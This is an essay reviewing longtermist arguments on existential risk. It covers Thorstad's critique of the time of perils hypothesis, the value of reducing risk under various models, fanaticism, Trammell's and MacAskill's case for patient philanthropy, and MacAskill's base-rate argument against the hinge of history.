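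Growth adds far more to the value of cutting risk when risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the later, more valuable centuries. With a risk of 0.2 percent per century, the same three kinds of growth make a 10 percent cut worth 50v, about 50,000v and about 75 million v respectively.

If value grew exponentially, by 25 percent or more every century, the growth would at least offset a 20 percent risk per century, and the expected value of the future would be infinite. Thorstad thinks nobody should expect such growth to continue forever. If income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would exceed 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. Value would also grow more slowly than income, because a person who is a million times richer is not a million times better off.

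The case also depends on how quickly humanity expands. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumed that humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. He found that spending $1 million on preventing extinction then does more good than spending it on global health if the risk is below about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad added the assumption that each colony needs a thousand years to mature before it sends out its own settlers. This slows the expansion and lowers the threshold to about 0.15 percent per century.

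The population might also shrink. In most rich countries, women have fewer than two children on average, and the global rate has fallen from over 5 in 1965 to about 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if it settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, roughly three times the number alive today, even without a catastrophe. If they are right, counting future people would make the case modestly stronger than present people's interests alone do, and raising the birth rate might increase the number of future people more than preventing extinction would.

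In the discussion Mathers started, Ryan Greenblatt replied that low fertility is unlikely to last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He added that some people want to create enormous numbers of digital minds, and that no clear group opposes them. Thorstad had already addressed the fertility point in his paper, noting that birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and that children only partly adopt their parents' attitudes to family size. He acknowledged that digital populations could behave very differently.

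A two-thousand-year projection based on a few decades of evidence can't rule out a large future population, but it is a reason not to treat the number of people that Earth or the galaxy could support as a forecast of how many will live there.

### What changes if risk falls

Now suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. If humanity gets through this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by 2 percentage points, and 2 percent of 10,000 centuries is 200, so the cut is worth about 200v, compared with 0.1v under constant risk.

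The dangerous period might last longer than a century. If it lasts N centuries, the cut is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S,

where S is the value of the safe future that follows. The first part is what humanity gains during the dangerous period, which is always less than fv. The second part is the extra chance of getting through all N centuries, multiplied by the value of the safe future. Thorstad calculates the result for several cases, and the column for a single dangerous century below follows from his formula.

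| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 1 century of danger | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 27v | 3v | 0.1v |

The case from the long-run future works only if the danger passes fairly soon and the risk then falls a long way. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend but can expect a long life afterwards. She should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted a year instead, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and should spend her money on enjoying the time she has.

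If the danger lasts only one century, reducing it by a given proportion is worth more when the risk is more severe, as intuition suggests. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth ten times as much as cutting a 2 percent risk by a tenth. A severe risk adds greatly to the long-run case if it is temporary, but little or nothing if it is permanent.

### Reasons to expect risk to fall

People who believe in the time of perils usually say that risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Thorstad observes that later technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain how people will learn to control what they invent. He considers three explanations and finds them all inconclusive.

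Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord compares it to a child who will acquire prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. Thorstad asks how much difference such virtues would make. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and so perhaps twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Compared with China or India, which each contain over 15 percent, the factor would be less than seven. Risk would have to fall much more, by a factor of 2,000 in the case that gives 200v. More patient institutions, such as commissioners who speak for future generations, might help a little, but voters may reject a government much more patient than they are.

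This objection is weaker than it looks, because risk need not fall in proportion to people's concern. A united world that cared twenty times as much about nuclear war might dismantle its weapons, which would cut the risk by far more than a factor of twenty. But Thorstad is right that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why we should expect humanity to unite or grow wise within a few centuries.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with a model of economic growth. The economy in the model produces consumption goods, which raise existential risk, and safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, an extra car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should devote a growing share of their work to safety. Under a range of assumptions, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Economists have suggested a similar pattern for pollution, which they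 call an environmental Kuznets curve.

Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for the time of perils, but has several doubts about it. Consumption drives climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered pandemics come mainly from technology, which plays a different role in the model. Spending on safety may also create new dangers. A machine that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, which is why Ord thinks developing such a machine would be a bad idea. Finally, Aschenbrenner shows what would happen if society divided its resources in the best way, but real countries have little incentive to pay for safety that mostly benefits foreigners and future people.

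Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would be a poor defence against misaligned superintelligence, or against people determined to spread a deadly pathogen. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, because disasters would take years to reach them. But people won't establish those for many centuries, and if risk stays high until then, surviving this century loses most of its value.

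Another argument is that advanced AI could end the period of danger, because a single AI system, or a government that controls one, might become powerful enough to prevent every other catastrophe. Thorstad sets this argument aside, saying in a footnote that the issues are too difficult to address in one paper. This is a serious gap, since Ord attributes most of this century's risk to AI, and AI might also determine how much risk remains afterwards.

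*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum critique of Thorstad's work, distinguishes state risks, which last as long as people remain in a dangerous condition, from transition risks, which people face once. Nuclear war is a state risk because it could happen in any year that countries have nuclear weapons. The development of superintelligence may be a transition risk. It could kill everyone, but if humanity survives it, that danger may not return. Assuming a constant hazard rate means treating the transition as if people had to repeat it every century.

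The critic thinks there is a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, whether a benevolent AI system, the settlement of space or an unforeseen development. When a commenter asked why he hadn't chosen 0.5 or 50 percent, he said the figure was only his subjective judgement, but he felt confident that 0.5 percent was too low. Nobody seems to have a better way to estimate this probability, so the dispute over the time of perils is largely about which guesses are reasonable.

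### How long a reduction lasts

In Thorstad's basic model, what people do now affects only this century's risk. But an international agency founded today might reduce risk for centuries. In the constant-risk model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N centuries of human life, so an agency that did this for 300 years would add 3v, where v is the value of one century of human life.

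A permanent reduction is worth more. If an act cuts the risk by a fraction f in every century, its value is f/(1 − f) × v/r. With a risk of 20 percent per century, a permanent cut of 10 percent is worth about 0.56v, and a permanent cut of 90 percent is worth 45v. Both values are modest for such remarkable achievements. But if the risk is 0.1 percent per century, halving it forever is worth 1,000v, because humanity would then last about 2,000 centuries on average instead of 1,000.

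Actions taken today seem very unlikely to halve the risk in the year 50,000. Thorstad describes keeping risk low over the long run as a problem of cooperation between generations. If people want risk to average one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, then about 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish its successors for being reckless.

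Some reductions in risk may last for much less than a century. In the discussion Mathers began, Vasco Grilo argued that the easiest way to prevent extinction in 2025 is to postpone it until 2026. He knew of no model showing how lower near-term risk would raise the chance of reaching lasting safety. A world that survives only because of a safety programme may be unusually dangerous. For example, if diplomats barely avert a nuclear war, the same leaders will still have the same missiles the following year.

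Grilo's point applies mostly to state risks, because a danger that arises only once is gone for good after people survive it. This gives some reason to favour measures against one-off dangers, or measures such as disarmament that end a dangerous condition, over measures that have to succeed again every year.

### Uncertainty about whether risk will fall

Nobody should be certain that existential risk will stay at 20 percent per century. Anyone who was would have to put humanity's chance of lasting a million years at about 1 in 10^969, and no evidence about the distant future could justify such confidence that humanity won't last that long.

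The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls the first figure plausible and the second much too low. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the yearly risk is at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of Stern's rate, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Someone who found the two rates equally credible should put the chance at about 18 percent, which is thousands of times higher than Stern's rate implies.

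This makes the future much more valuable, but it doesn't raise the value of cutting risk by a given percentage. If the lower rate applies in every century, it applies in this one too, so there is less risk to remove. A 10 percent cut is worth 0.1v at either rate, so it is also worth 0.1v to someone who doesn't know which rate is right. The cut is worth more only if there is some chance that risk is high now and will be low later.

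Even a small chance that risk will fall later has a large effect on the expected value. Suppose you are 99 percent confident that risk will stay at 20 percent, but think there is a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 0.01 percent after this century. The unlikely case contributes 1 percent of 200v, or 2v, while the constant-risk case contributes about 0.1v, so the unlikely case provides around 95 percent of the total value. It would still contribute as much as the constant-risk case if its chance were only 1 in 2,000. With the critic's 5 or 10 percent, and the same fall in risk, it would contribute 10v or 20v.

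In his 2022 paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that a hypothesis can be probably false and still account for most of the expected value, so showing that the arguments for it are inconclusive isn't enough to dismiss it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog agreed in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He argued that anyone who concludes that the future has little expected value must think there is almost no chance that humanity will reduce existential risk to nearly zero.

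In a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad called this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objected that his opponents assign a convenient probability to a strong claim without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with enormous stakes. In one of his examples, everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Nobody gives that a 1 percent chance, and he would be comfortable giving it less than 1 in 10^100.

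Thorstad also noted that the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis require several conditions to hold together. Existential risk must be 10 to 20 percent this century, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He saw no obvious reason to put the probability of all these conditions holding near 1 percent, or even near 1 in 100,000.

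Chappell answered in the comments that the Christmas carol scenario is not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He said he had used 1 percent to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the probability is negligible. Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether the probability is very low, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000.

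Chappell seems right. A risk of 0.01 percent per century is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, so the case that gives 200v is one in which people bring nearly all man-made dangers under control. Humanity lived with roughly that level of risk for most of its history. Getting back to it will be difficult, because people will still know how to make nuclear weapons and pathogens. But the parts of the hypothesis support one another, since an institution or technology strong enough to cut risk by a factor of 2,000 might well be strong enough to keep it low. A probability of 1 in 2,000 seems too small for such a development, though it may be reasonable for the claim that humanity will last a billion years.

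### Small probabilities of vast value

Some philosophers would refuse to act on such a hypothesis even if the expected value is high. They object to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is always better than a modest outcome that is certain. A fanatic would give up saving a thousand people for certain in exchange for a 1 in 10^30 chance of saving 10^40 people.

How far this objection applies depends on the size of the programme. Suppose a large international effort would reduce this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that survival leads to lasting safety. The effort then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of securing a very long future that humanity would otherwise lose. People routinely take precautions against much less likely events. Greaves and MacAskill mention that cyclists wear helmets even though riding 35 miles carries only about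 a 1 in a million risk of death.

Spending less money gives a smaller chance of making the difference. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for $1 billion spent on AI was 1 in 100,000. If there is also only a 1 percent chance that lasting safety follows, the probability of securing the long future is 1 in 10 million. Thorstad lists several proposals for how small a probability must be before people may ignore it. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, so both would ignore a chance of 1 in 10 million. The philosopher Bradley Monton's limit is 5 in 10^16, so he would not. Judging each billion dollars separately is also odd, since a hundred such grants together might have a chance that nobody would ignore.

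Thorstad also worries about longtermists making many concessions at once. Suppose they claim that reducing existential risk is 10^15 times better than the best alternative. A critic raises doubts about population growth, and they reply that their case can survive losing a factor of 10^8. Another raises doubts about the time of perils, and they give up a factor of 10^9. Their case survives either concession alone, but the two together amount to a factor of 10^17, which is larger than the original advantage. Thorstad calls his strategy "shedding zeroes".

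Large numbers with little evidence behind them call for caution. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, gives a 0.01 percent chance to a future with 10^52 happy people, and infers that cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10^20 would create 10^28 lives. Such multiplication can justify almost any expense, and a limit on tiny probabilities would rule it out. But a 1 percent chance that risk will fall later reduces the expected value of the future by only a factor of 100, compared with certainty that it will fall. Tarsney similarly concluded that longtermism in general may depend either on "plausible but non-obvious empirical claims" or on a tolerance for fanaticism.

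### What the long-run future supports if risk stays high

The constant-risk model supports a good deal of spending, even though it assumes that risk never falls. Shulman and Thornley's package of measures would cost $400 billion. Suppose a package at that price cut the risk of extinction this century by 0.1 percentage points, and the risk in every later century were 20 percent. If humanity survived this century, it would last another five centuries on average, so the package would add half a year to its expected future. For eight billion people, that is four billion years of life at $100 per year, which is about as cost-effective as the best health charities. If the package cut the risk by 0.5 points, it would be five times as cost-effective.

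Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, and that some measures may be worth their cost for people alive today. His argument defeats the stronger claim that severe risk alone makes preventing extinction astronomically better than everything else. To defend that claim, longtermists need a reasonable chance that risk will fall a long way and stay low.

They don't also need the claim that ours is the most important time in history. Suppose risk is 20 percent in each of the next five centuries and 0.01 percent per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth 82v. The same cut in the fifth century will be worth 200v, because people then will have only one dangerous century left to get through. Ours would be the least influential of the five, but reducing its risk would still be worth 82 centuries of human life.

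However, the people of the fifth century may never exist. Humanity has a 41 percent chance of surviving until then, and 41 percent of 200v is 82v. A 10 percent cut is therefore worth the same today whichever of the five centuries it occurs in, so whether to act now or wait depends on how much risk reduction the money could buy at each time.

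## The case for saving resources and acting later

A donor can agree that existential risk is severe and that reducing it is worth a great deal, and still put the money in the stock market. Defenders of the patient view reject the claim that spending should be prompt because the severity of a risk doesn't show that a particular sum will do more good this year than in 50 or 200 years.

Philip Trammell has developed the view in most detail. In the podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he said that the current year is probably not the best one for spending your money, just as the needy person you happen to pass in the street is probably not the one who could make the best use of it. He also found it a little suspicious that people working on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk had so often concluded that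 their own cause needed money right away.

### What a donor gains by waiting

MacAskill starts with compound interest. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so $1 million becomes about $17 billion. The rest of the world will probably get richer too, but if the return is one percentage point higher than world economic growth, the fund's share of the world economy still grows sevenfold over that time. And if civilisation might last for billions of years, delaying by a few centuries gives up only a tiny part of the future the money could affect.

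A larger fund is no better if the cost of doing good rises just as fast. Trammell thinks the cost will usually rise more slowly, because most people are impatient. Suppose people will be richer next year, so that it will take $1.04 to benefit someone as much as $1 does today. If people cared about next year as much as this one, they would lend at 4 percent. But they care less about later pleasures and pains, and less about their descendants than about themselves, so they demand, say, 6 percent. A donor who cares equally about all times can then earn 6 percent a year while the cost of doing good rises by 4 percent, so waiting 200 years lets that donor do about 45 times as much good.

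Land prices illustrate this. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys land and leases it out for the first century therefore pays, in effect, only about a tenth of the full price to use it from then on.

But people who receive charity can invest too. In an example from Yarrow Bouchard's *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), a donor gives $10 billion to poor people, who put it in an index fund that earns 7 percent a year. By 2126 they have $8.68 trillion. So compound growth alone doesn't favour a charitable fund over a gift. A fund does better only if the donor wants the money saved for longer than the recipients would save it. This objection matters less for existential risk, since nobody can give money today to the people a catastrophe in 2126 would kill.

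Trammell's reasoning about impatience applies best to giving people money or other things they want to consume. The cost of reducing existential risk may change quite differently over time. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a forum post that favours saving in general, concedes that there is no simple model or empirical finding about how that cost changes.

### What later people may know

The other main reason to wait is that later people may make better decisions. In MacAskill's example, a donor has a 60 percent chance of using resources well and a later person has an 80 percent chance, so passing the resources on raises their expected value by a third. The donor should pass them on even if up to a quarter of them are lost in the process.

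People in the future may also find better uses for the money. Suppose the best use today is worth 1 unit, and someone later has an even chance of finding a use worth 2 units or one worth only 0.5. Waiting is then worth 1.25 units on average, so a donor should wait. If the chance of finding the better use is only 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.65 units on average, and the donor should spend now.

Saved money is useless if humanity dies out before anyone spends it. Leaving growth aside, saving the money for a later person with an 80 percent chance of choosing correctly is better than spending it now with a 60 percent chance only if the money has more than a 75 percent chance of reaching that person. At Ord's estimate of a one in six risk per century, humanity has an 83 percent chance of surviving the next hundred years but only a 69 percent chance of surviving two hundred.

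MacAskill also gives an inductive argument that later people will be more influential. He thinks that a well-educated European in 1600 should have saved money for us instead of spending it. Such a person might have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. He would probably have thought slavery natural and approved of torturing heretics. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humanity then as they do now, but nobody knew about these dangers or could have done anything about them.

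MacAskill admits that the comparison with 1920 or 1970 is less clear. By 1970, computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had already identified possible dangers from AI. But there was little anyone could do about them, and scientists didn't develop the idea of nuclear winter until the 1980s. Population ethics, which studies how to value the existence of future people, became a serious field only after Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. If people have become more influential mainly by learning more, and they go on learning, people in 2100 should be more influential than we are.

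However, some people in the past did know where money was needed. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, suggested to Trammell that a thoughtful donor in the 1950s or 1960s might have prioritized preventing nuclear war, as some foundations did. Trammell replied that such people are easy to pick out in hindsight, but agreed that there were arguments on both sides. The comparison is also biased towards waiting, because only people who have survived any catastrophe since 1960 can look back and wish that donors had saved their money.

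Better knowledge also depends on someone funding research. MacAskill lists important questions that nobody can yet answer, such as how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone. People in 2075 will understand this better if researchers work on it before then. If every donor waited for answers, researchers would find fewer of them, so the argument for waiting until we know more also supports some spending on research now.

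MacAskill argues that the case for waiting will eventually weaken, because learning will slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to affect. He therefore doesn't think the argument implies that nobody should ever spend, even if later people will always know more. Trammell suggested that donors might start spending if, say, a hundred years passed without anyone discovering an important new consideration.

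### Trammell's model

MacAskill uses a model from Trammell (2020), *Discounting for patient philanthropists*. In this model, the good that a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly the returns diminish, and a scale factor for how good the opportunities are at that time. The scale factor is what MacAskill means by influence. The model also has a discount rate, δ, which includes the yearly risk of human extinction, since saved money does no good if humanity goes extinct before it is spent.

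Spending x after t years does e^(−δt) × s × x^(1−γ)/(1−γ) units of good, where s is the scale factor and γ measures how quickly returns diminish. If γ is 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the good. If γ is 1, log x replaces x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and every doubling of the spending adds the same amount of good.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, works out the best plan for a single funder when opportunities stay equally good. If the interest rate is r, the funder should spend the same share of the fund each year:

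α = (rγ − r + δ)/γ.

If γ, which measures how quickly the returns to spending diminish, is 1, the best share of a fund to spend each year (α) equals the discount rate (δ), whatever the interest rate. A one in six risk of extinction per century is about 0.18 percent a year. If that is the only reason to discount, a $1 billion fund should spend $1.8 million in its first year and invest the rest. If returns diminish faster (γ = 2) and the interest rate is 5 percent, the fund should spend about 2.6 percent a year. If γ is 0.5, the formula for α gives a negative number. Lowering any positive spending rate then improves the outcome, but never spending anything is the worst plan, so no best plan exists.

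A severe risk justifies spending only 0.18 percent of the fund each year because δ represents extinction only as something that might spoil the donor's plans. Its value would be the same if nobody could prevent extinction. The opportunity to reduce the risk belongs in the scale factor. If money can reduce the risk far more in the next 20 years than later, the scale factor starts high and falls, and the donor should spend much faster.

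Suppose that $1 billion could cut this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points. Invested at 5 percent, it would grow to about $130 billion in a hundred years. If a given cut in risk is equally valuable at both times, and there is a one in six chance that humanity will be gone by then, waiting does more good as long as the $130 billion can cut the risk by more than 0.012 percentage points. That is only slightly more than $1 billion could achieve today, so the case for waiting would be strong even with steeply diminishing returns. But if the danger has passed by then, the money can't reduce it.

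The best time to spend depends partly on whether risk will fall. The long-run case for reducing risk is strongest if humanity will soon be much safer, but a donor who waits would then miss the chance to help it through the dangerous period. A longtermist who expects the danger to end fairly soon therefore has a good reason to spend before it does. If risk stays high for thousands of years, donors lose less by waiting.

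### Other people's spending

A donor also has to consider what others will do. In his 2024 paper, Trammell models two funders who care about the same cause, one of whom discounts the future more heavily. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until a certain date, and the patient funder pays for everything after that. The patient funder can wait because the impatient one is already paying for the early work.

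The wait can be long. Suppose γ is 1, the impatient funder discounts at 2 percent a year and the patient one at 0.2 percent. The patient funder should then wait 81 years under Trammell's formula if the two start with equal sums, and about 300 years if the patient funder starts with a hundredth as much. In the forum discussion of *The case for ignoring the world's current ...*, Trammell gave rough figures of 50 years for a narrow cause with two equally rich funders and perhaps a thousand years for a fund that aims to raise people's consumption in general. He added that the latter fund would "probably never make it", but that waiting was still the best policy for expected welfare.

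Few supporters of the patient view would save everything. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on ...* quotes Ben Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, as saying that even the view's keenest supporters might spend half a percent of their resources instead of 4 percent.

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, Trammell thought patient donors should probably keep saving, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments would already be willing to pay to reduce it. He thought they should wait until they were rich enough to do more about such crises, or until a crisis threatened unusually long-lasting harm. An existential catastrophe is permanent, so by this reasoning a serious threat of one is the kind of crisis patient donors are saving for.

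### How influential the present has to be

People who want to spend now could say that an enormously influential time is good enough, even if it isn't the most influential ever. MacAskill rejects this reply for two reasons. First, on the view he associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the creation of superintelligence will settle the whole future, so the people alive for it must be among the most influential ever. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that those people have so much influence must also doubt this view of superintelligence, and perhaps change their priorities. Second, if a later time will be even more influential, longtermists could save their resources for it.

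His second reason works only if the resources can reach that later time. MacAskill accepts that it may be impossible to pass on money for much more than a thousand years, so he considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential people who will live over the next 1,000 years. This is easier to believe than the full hinge claim because it compares us with billions of people instead of trillions upon trillions. He still thinks it unlikely, partly because of base rates. We may be unusual in living on a single planet during fast economic growth, but he thinks people in the next few centuries will plausibly be just as influential for the same reasons.

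Trammell similarly told Wiblin and colleagues that even if influence stays high for the next 400 years, he would invest now and spend much more near the end of that period. Anyone arguing for large spending today has to show that this year or the next ten years are far more influential than later ones. But he also thought that, because funds can fail, donors should spend now rather than wait a very long time if this century is the most influential of the next ten centuries.

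Donors who want to spend now don't need to show that ours is the most influential time in history, but they do need to compare the present with the times their money could reach. That comparison depends on how much a fund is likely to grow and whether it will survive, as well as on how influential each time is. A small advantage for the present is no reason to spend now if a fund can reliably grow 17,000-fold, but if the fund is likely to fail, a donor may do better to spend today even if some later century will be more influential.

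### Where spending ends and investing begins

The patient view contrasts direct spending with investment, but this distinction is less clear than it looks. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) notes that MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment. Yet MacAskill says that people in 1600 might have been able to shape values for a long time through religious institutions, and he seems to count that as direct spending. If investment meant using resources to benefit the distant future, everything longtermists recommend would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between the two. Mogensen thinks the deepest problems with MacAskill's argument come from this unclear distinction.

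Many ways of reducing existential risk are also hard to classify as either spending or investment. Training virologists costs money now and brings benefits throughout their careers. Preventing extinction also resembles an investment, because it keeps alive the people who could reduce risk later. When Wiblin suggested that building a movement might bring in resources faster than the stock market, Trammell called it a really good point. The patient view might therefore support spending a lot of money now on training and recruitment.

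Mogensen also argues that the inductive argument compares the wrong quantities. To decide whether to spend or invest, a donor needs to know how much more good one would do than the other. Suppose a dollar did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become a hundred times as effective, but donors in 1600 had no reason to prefer saving, and donors today have none either. MacAskill compares only what people could achieve by spending directly at different times, so his evidence doesn't show that we should save.

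Mogensen also notes that a trend of increasing influence requires more than a contrast between ourselves and everyone before us. MacAskill says little to show that people in 1600, for example, were more influential than people in 1400. And if earlier people lacked influence because of their ignorance, it is unclear whether to use their beliefs or ours to judge what they could have achieved. Mogensen suggests imagining that they tried to do as much good as possible, using their beliefs to predict what they would have chosen and ours to judge how much good it would have done.

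Mogensen is right that a rise in influence isn't enough reason to save, but MacAskill has a separate argument. Compound returns and better decisions by later people are reasons to invest even if influence has not risen over time. How strong these reasons are depends on whether the money will still be there, and still serve its purpose, when those people need it.

### What can happen to a fund

A fund can lose its money to thieves, governments or wars, and its trustees can drift away from the founder's aims. Trammell described two attempts to save for very long periods. Benjamin Franklin left money to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years, with a partial payout after the first hundred. By 1990, Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Trammell thought Franklin might have done more good this way than by spending the money at once, but not astronomically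 more. A man named Holdeen set up a trust to pay his descendants in a thousand years. After he died, his children sued, arguing in part that the trust would take over the world, and the judge let them have the money.

The table gives the expected size of a fund after 200 years for each dollar invested, assuming a one in six risk of extinction per century. The 2 percent column can also represent a fund that earns more while the cost of doing good rises.

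| Yearly chance of losing the fund | 5% return | 2% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $12,000 | $36 |
| 1% | $1,600 | $4.90 |
| 2% | $210 | $0.64 |
| 5% | $0.42 | $0.001 |

The risk of extinction makes little difference, reducing the 17,000-fold gain to 12,000-fold. A small yearly chance of losing the fund for other reasons reduces it far more. The gain also depends on the rate of return, and past returns may be a poor guide. American shares have earned about 7 percent a year over the past century, but Wiblin noted that investors in some other countries, such as Russia, lost everything. Trammell agreed that this makes the American figure too optimistic, and used lower returns in his own work.

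He also argued that uncertainty about the rate of return favours saving. If a fund has an even chance of earning nothing or 10 percent a year for a century, it will grow about 6,900-fold on average, compared with 130-fold at a guaranteed 5 percent. But all of that advantage comes from the 10 percent case, in which the fund grows nearly 14,000-fold. If the original sum could have removed a thousandth of existential risk, the larger fund could remove at most 1,000 times as much. Diminishing returns therefore weaken this argument considerably.

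The risk of extinction may also affect what a fund earns. If everyone knew that humanity had a 1 percent chance of dying out each year, lenders would demand interest rates about 1 percentage point higher, which would compensate a patient donor for the risk. Interest rates didn't rise much during the Cuban missile crisis, and Trammell thought this was because people didn't know how dangerous it was. Investors may also be underestimating existential risk today. If so, they won't demand enough extra interest, and donors who recognize the risk have less reason to wait.

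Laws can also prevent patient saving. American foundations must pay out at least 5 percent of their assets each year, although trusts need not. Trammell finds that if impatient funders supply nearly all the money for a cause, a small patient funder could lose almost as much from such a rule as from having its whole fund confiscated.

### Whose decision it is

MacAskill and Trammell are mainly advising a small group of altruists who care equally about all generations and control little of the world's money. These donors have to decide whether their next dollar would do more good now or later, given what everyone else already spends. Waiting could do more good even if the world as a whole spends far too little now.

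Governments can't all follow the advice to wait. In Trammell's model, the patient funder waits while someone else pays for the early work. If governments waited too, nobody would pay for even the cheapest and most effective protection, so the next dollar spent on it would do much more good. A government also has duties to the people it governs now, whom a fund that pays out in 2226 won't protect.

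A government collects taxes every year and can borrow in an emergency, so it can pay for protection this decade and again in the next. According to research that Trammell surveys, patient governments that want to leave more for later generations often do better to subsidise private investment and tax consumption than to run a fund themselves, because public saving can displace private saving.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already allows for the return on invested money. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their $400 billion package saves American lives worth $1.27 trillion at the end of a decade. If the government instead invested the $400 billion at 7 percent, it would have about $787 billion by then, so spending the money on protection is the better choice by this standard.

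A supporter of the patient view could reply that the $787 billion would buy more protection if spent in the following decade. If returns to spending didn't diminish, it would cut the risk by nearly 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.1. A donor who cares equally about both decades would prefer the larger cut, while a government that discounts at 7 percent would be indifferent. But returns probably do diminish, so the government should prefer to act now unless it expects better measures to become available.

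For some measures, it is reasonable to expect that money will buy more protection later. If a new kind of protective mask will cost half as much in two years, a government might sensibly buy only a small stock today. But it can't postpone everything, because some protection takes years to build and some is useful only before a dangerous technology spreads.

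## Whether risk can be severe if the present is not special

The argument from risk alone assumes that people can believe that existential risk is severe without taking a view on the hinge claim. That assumption could be wrong, because the reasons for doubting the hinge claim might also be reasons for doubting that the risk is severe, or because a severe risk might be enough to make the present special.

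### MacAskill's base-rate argument

MacAskill's main reason for doubting the hinge claim is that very few of the people who ever live can be among the most influential. He starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, the principle that before considering any evidence about yourself, you should reason as if you were a random member of the whole population. The prior probability (before any evidence) that you are one of the 1,000 strongest people in the UK is therefore 1,000 in 66.4 million.

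MacAskill applies this to everyone who will ever live. Like Bostrom, he estimates 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth. If it also settled 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's stars, with as many people around each, the total would be 10^24, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability that you are among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only 100 trillion people are still to come, the probability is one in 100 million.

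A tiny prior probability isn't enough to reject a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who watches the deal should believe the order they see. But MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the most influential time in history is "fishy" as well as improbable, like dealing every suit in perfect order from two to ace. Anyone who saw that should suspect that the pack wasn't shuffled. Likewise, people who conclude that they live at such a time should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, since a mistake is much more likely than such a coincidence.

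He gives several reasons to expect mistakes. We notice what is happening around us more easily than what happened long ago or will happen later. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, as MacAskill does, may also overstate the danger without realising it. And people have often overestimated the danger of new inventions, such as trains and bicycles.

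A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill says that a randomised trial with a barely significant result has a Bayes factor of about 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. Raising the probability of the hinge claim from one in 100 million to one in ten would take a factor of about 10 million. The evidence for the claim is mostly informal arguments about things that haven't happened yet, and he doubts that it is nearly that strong.

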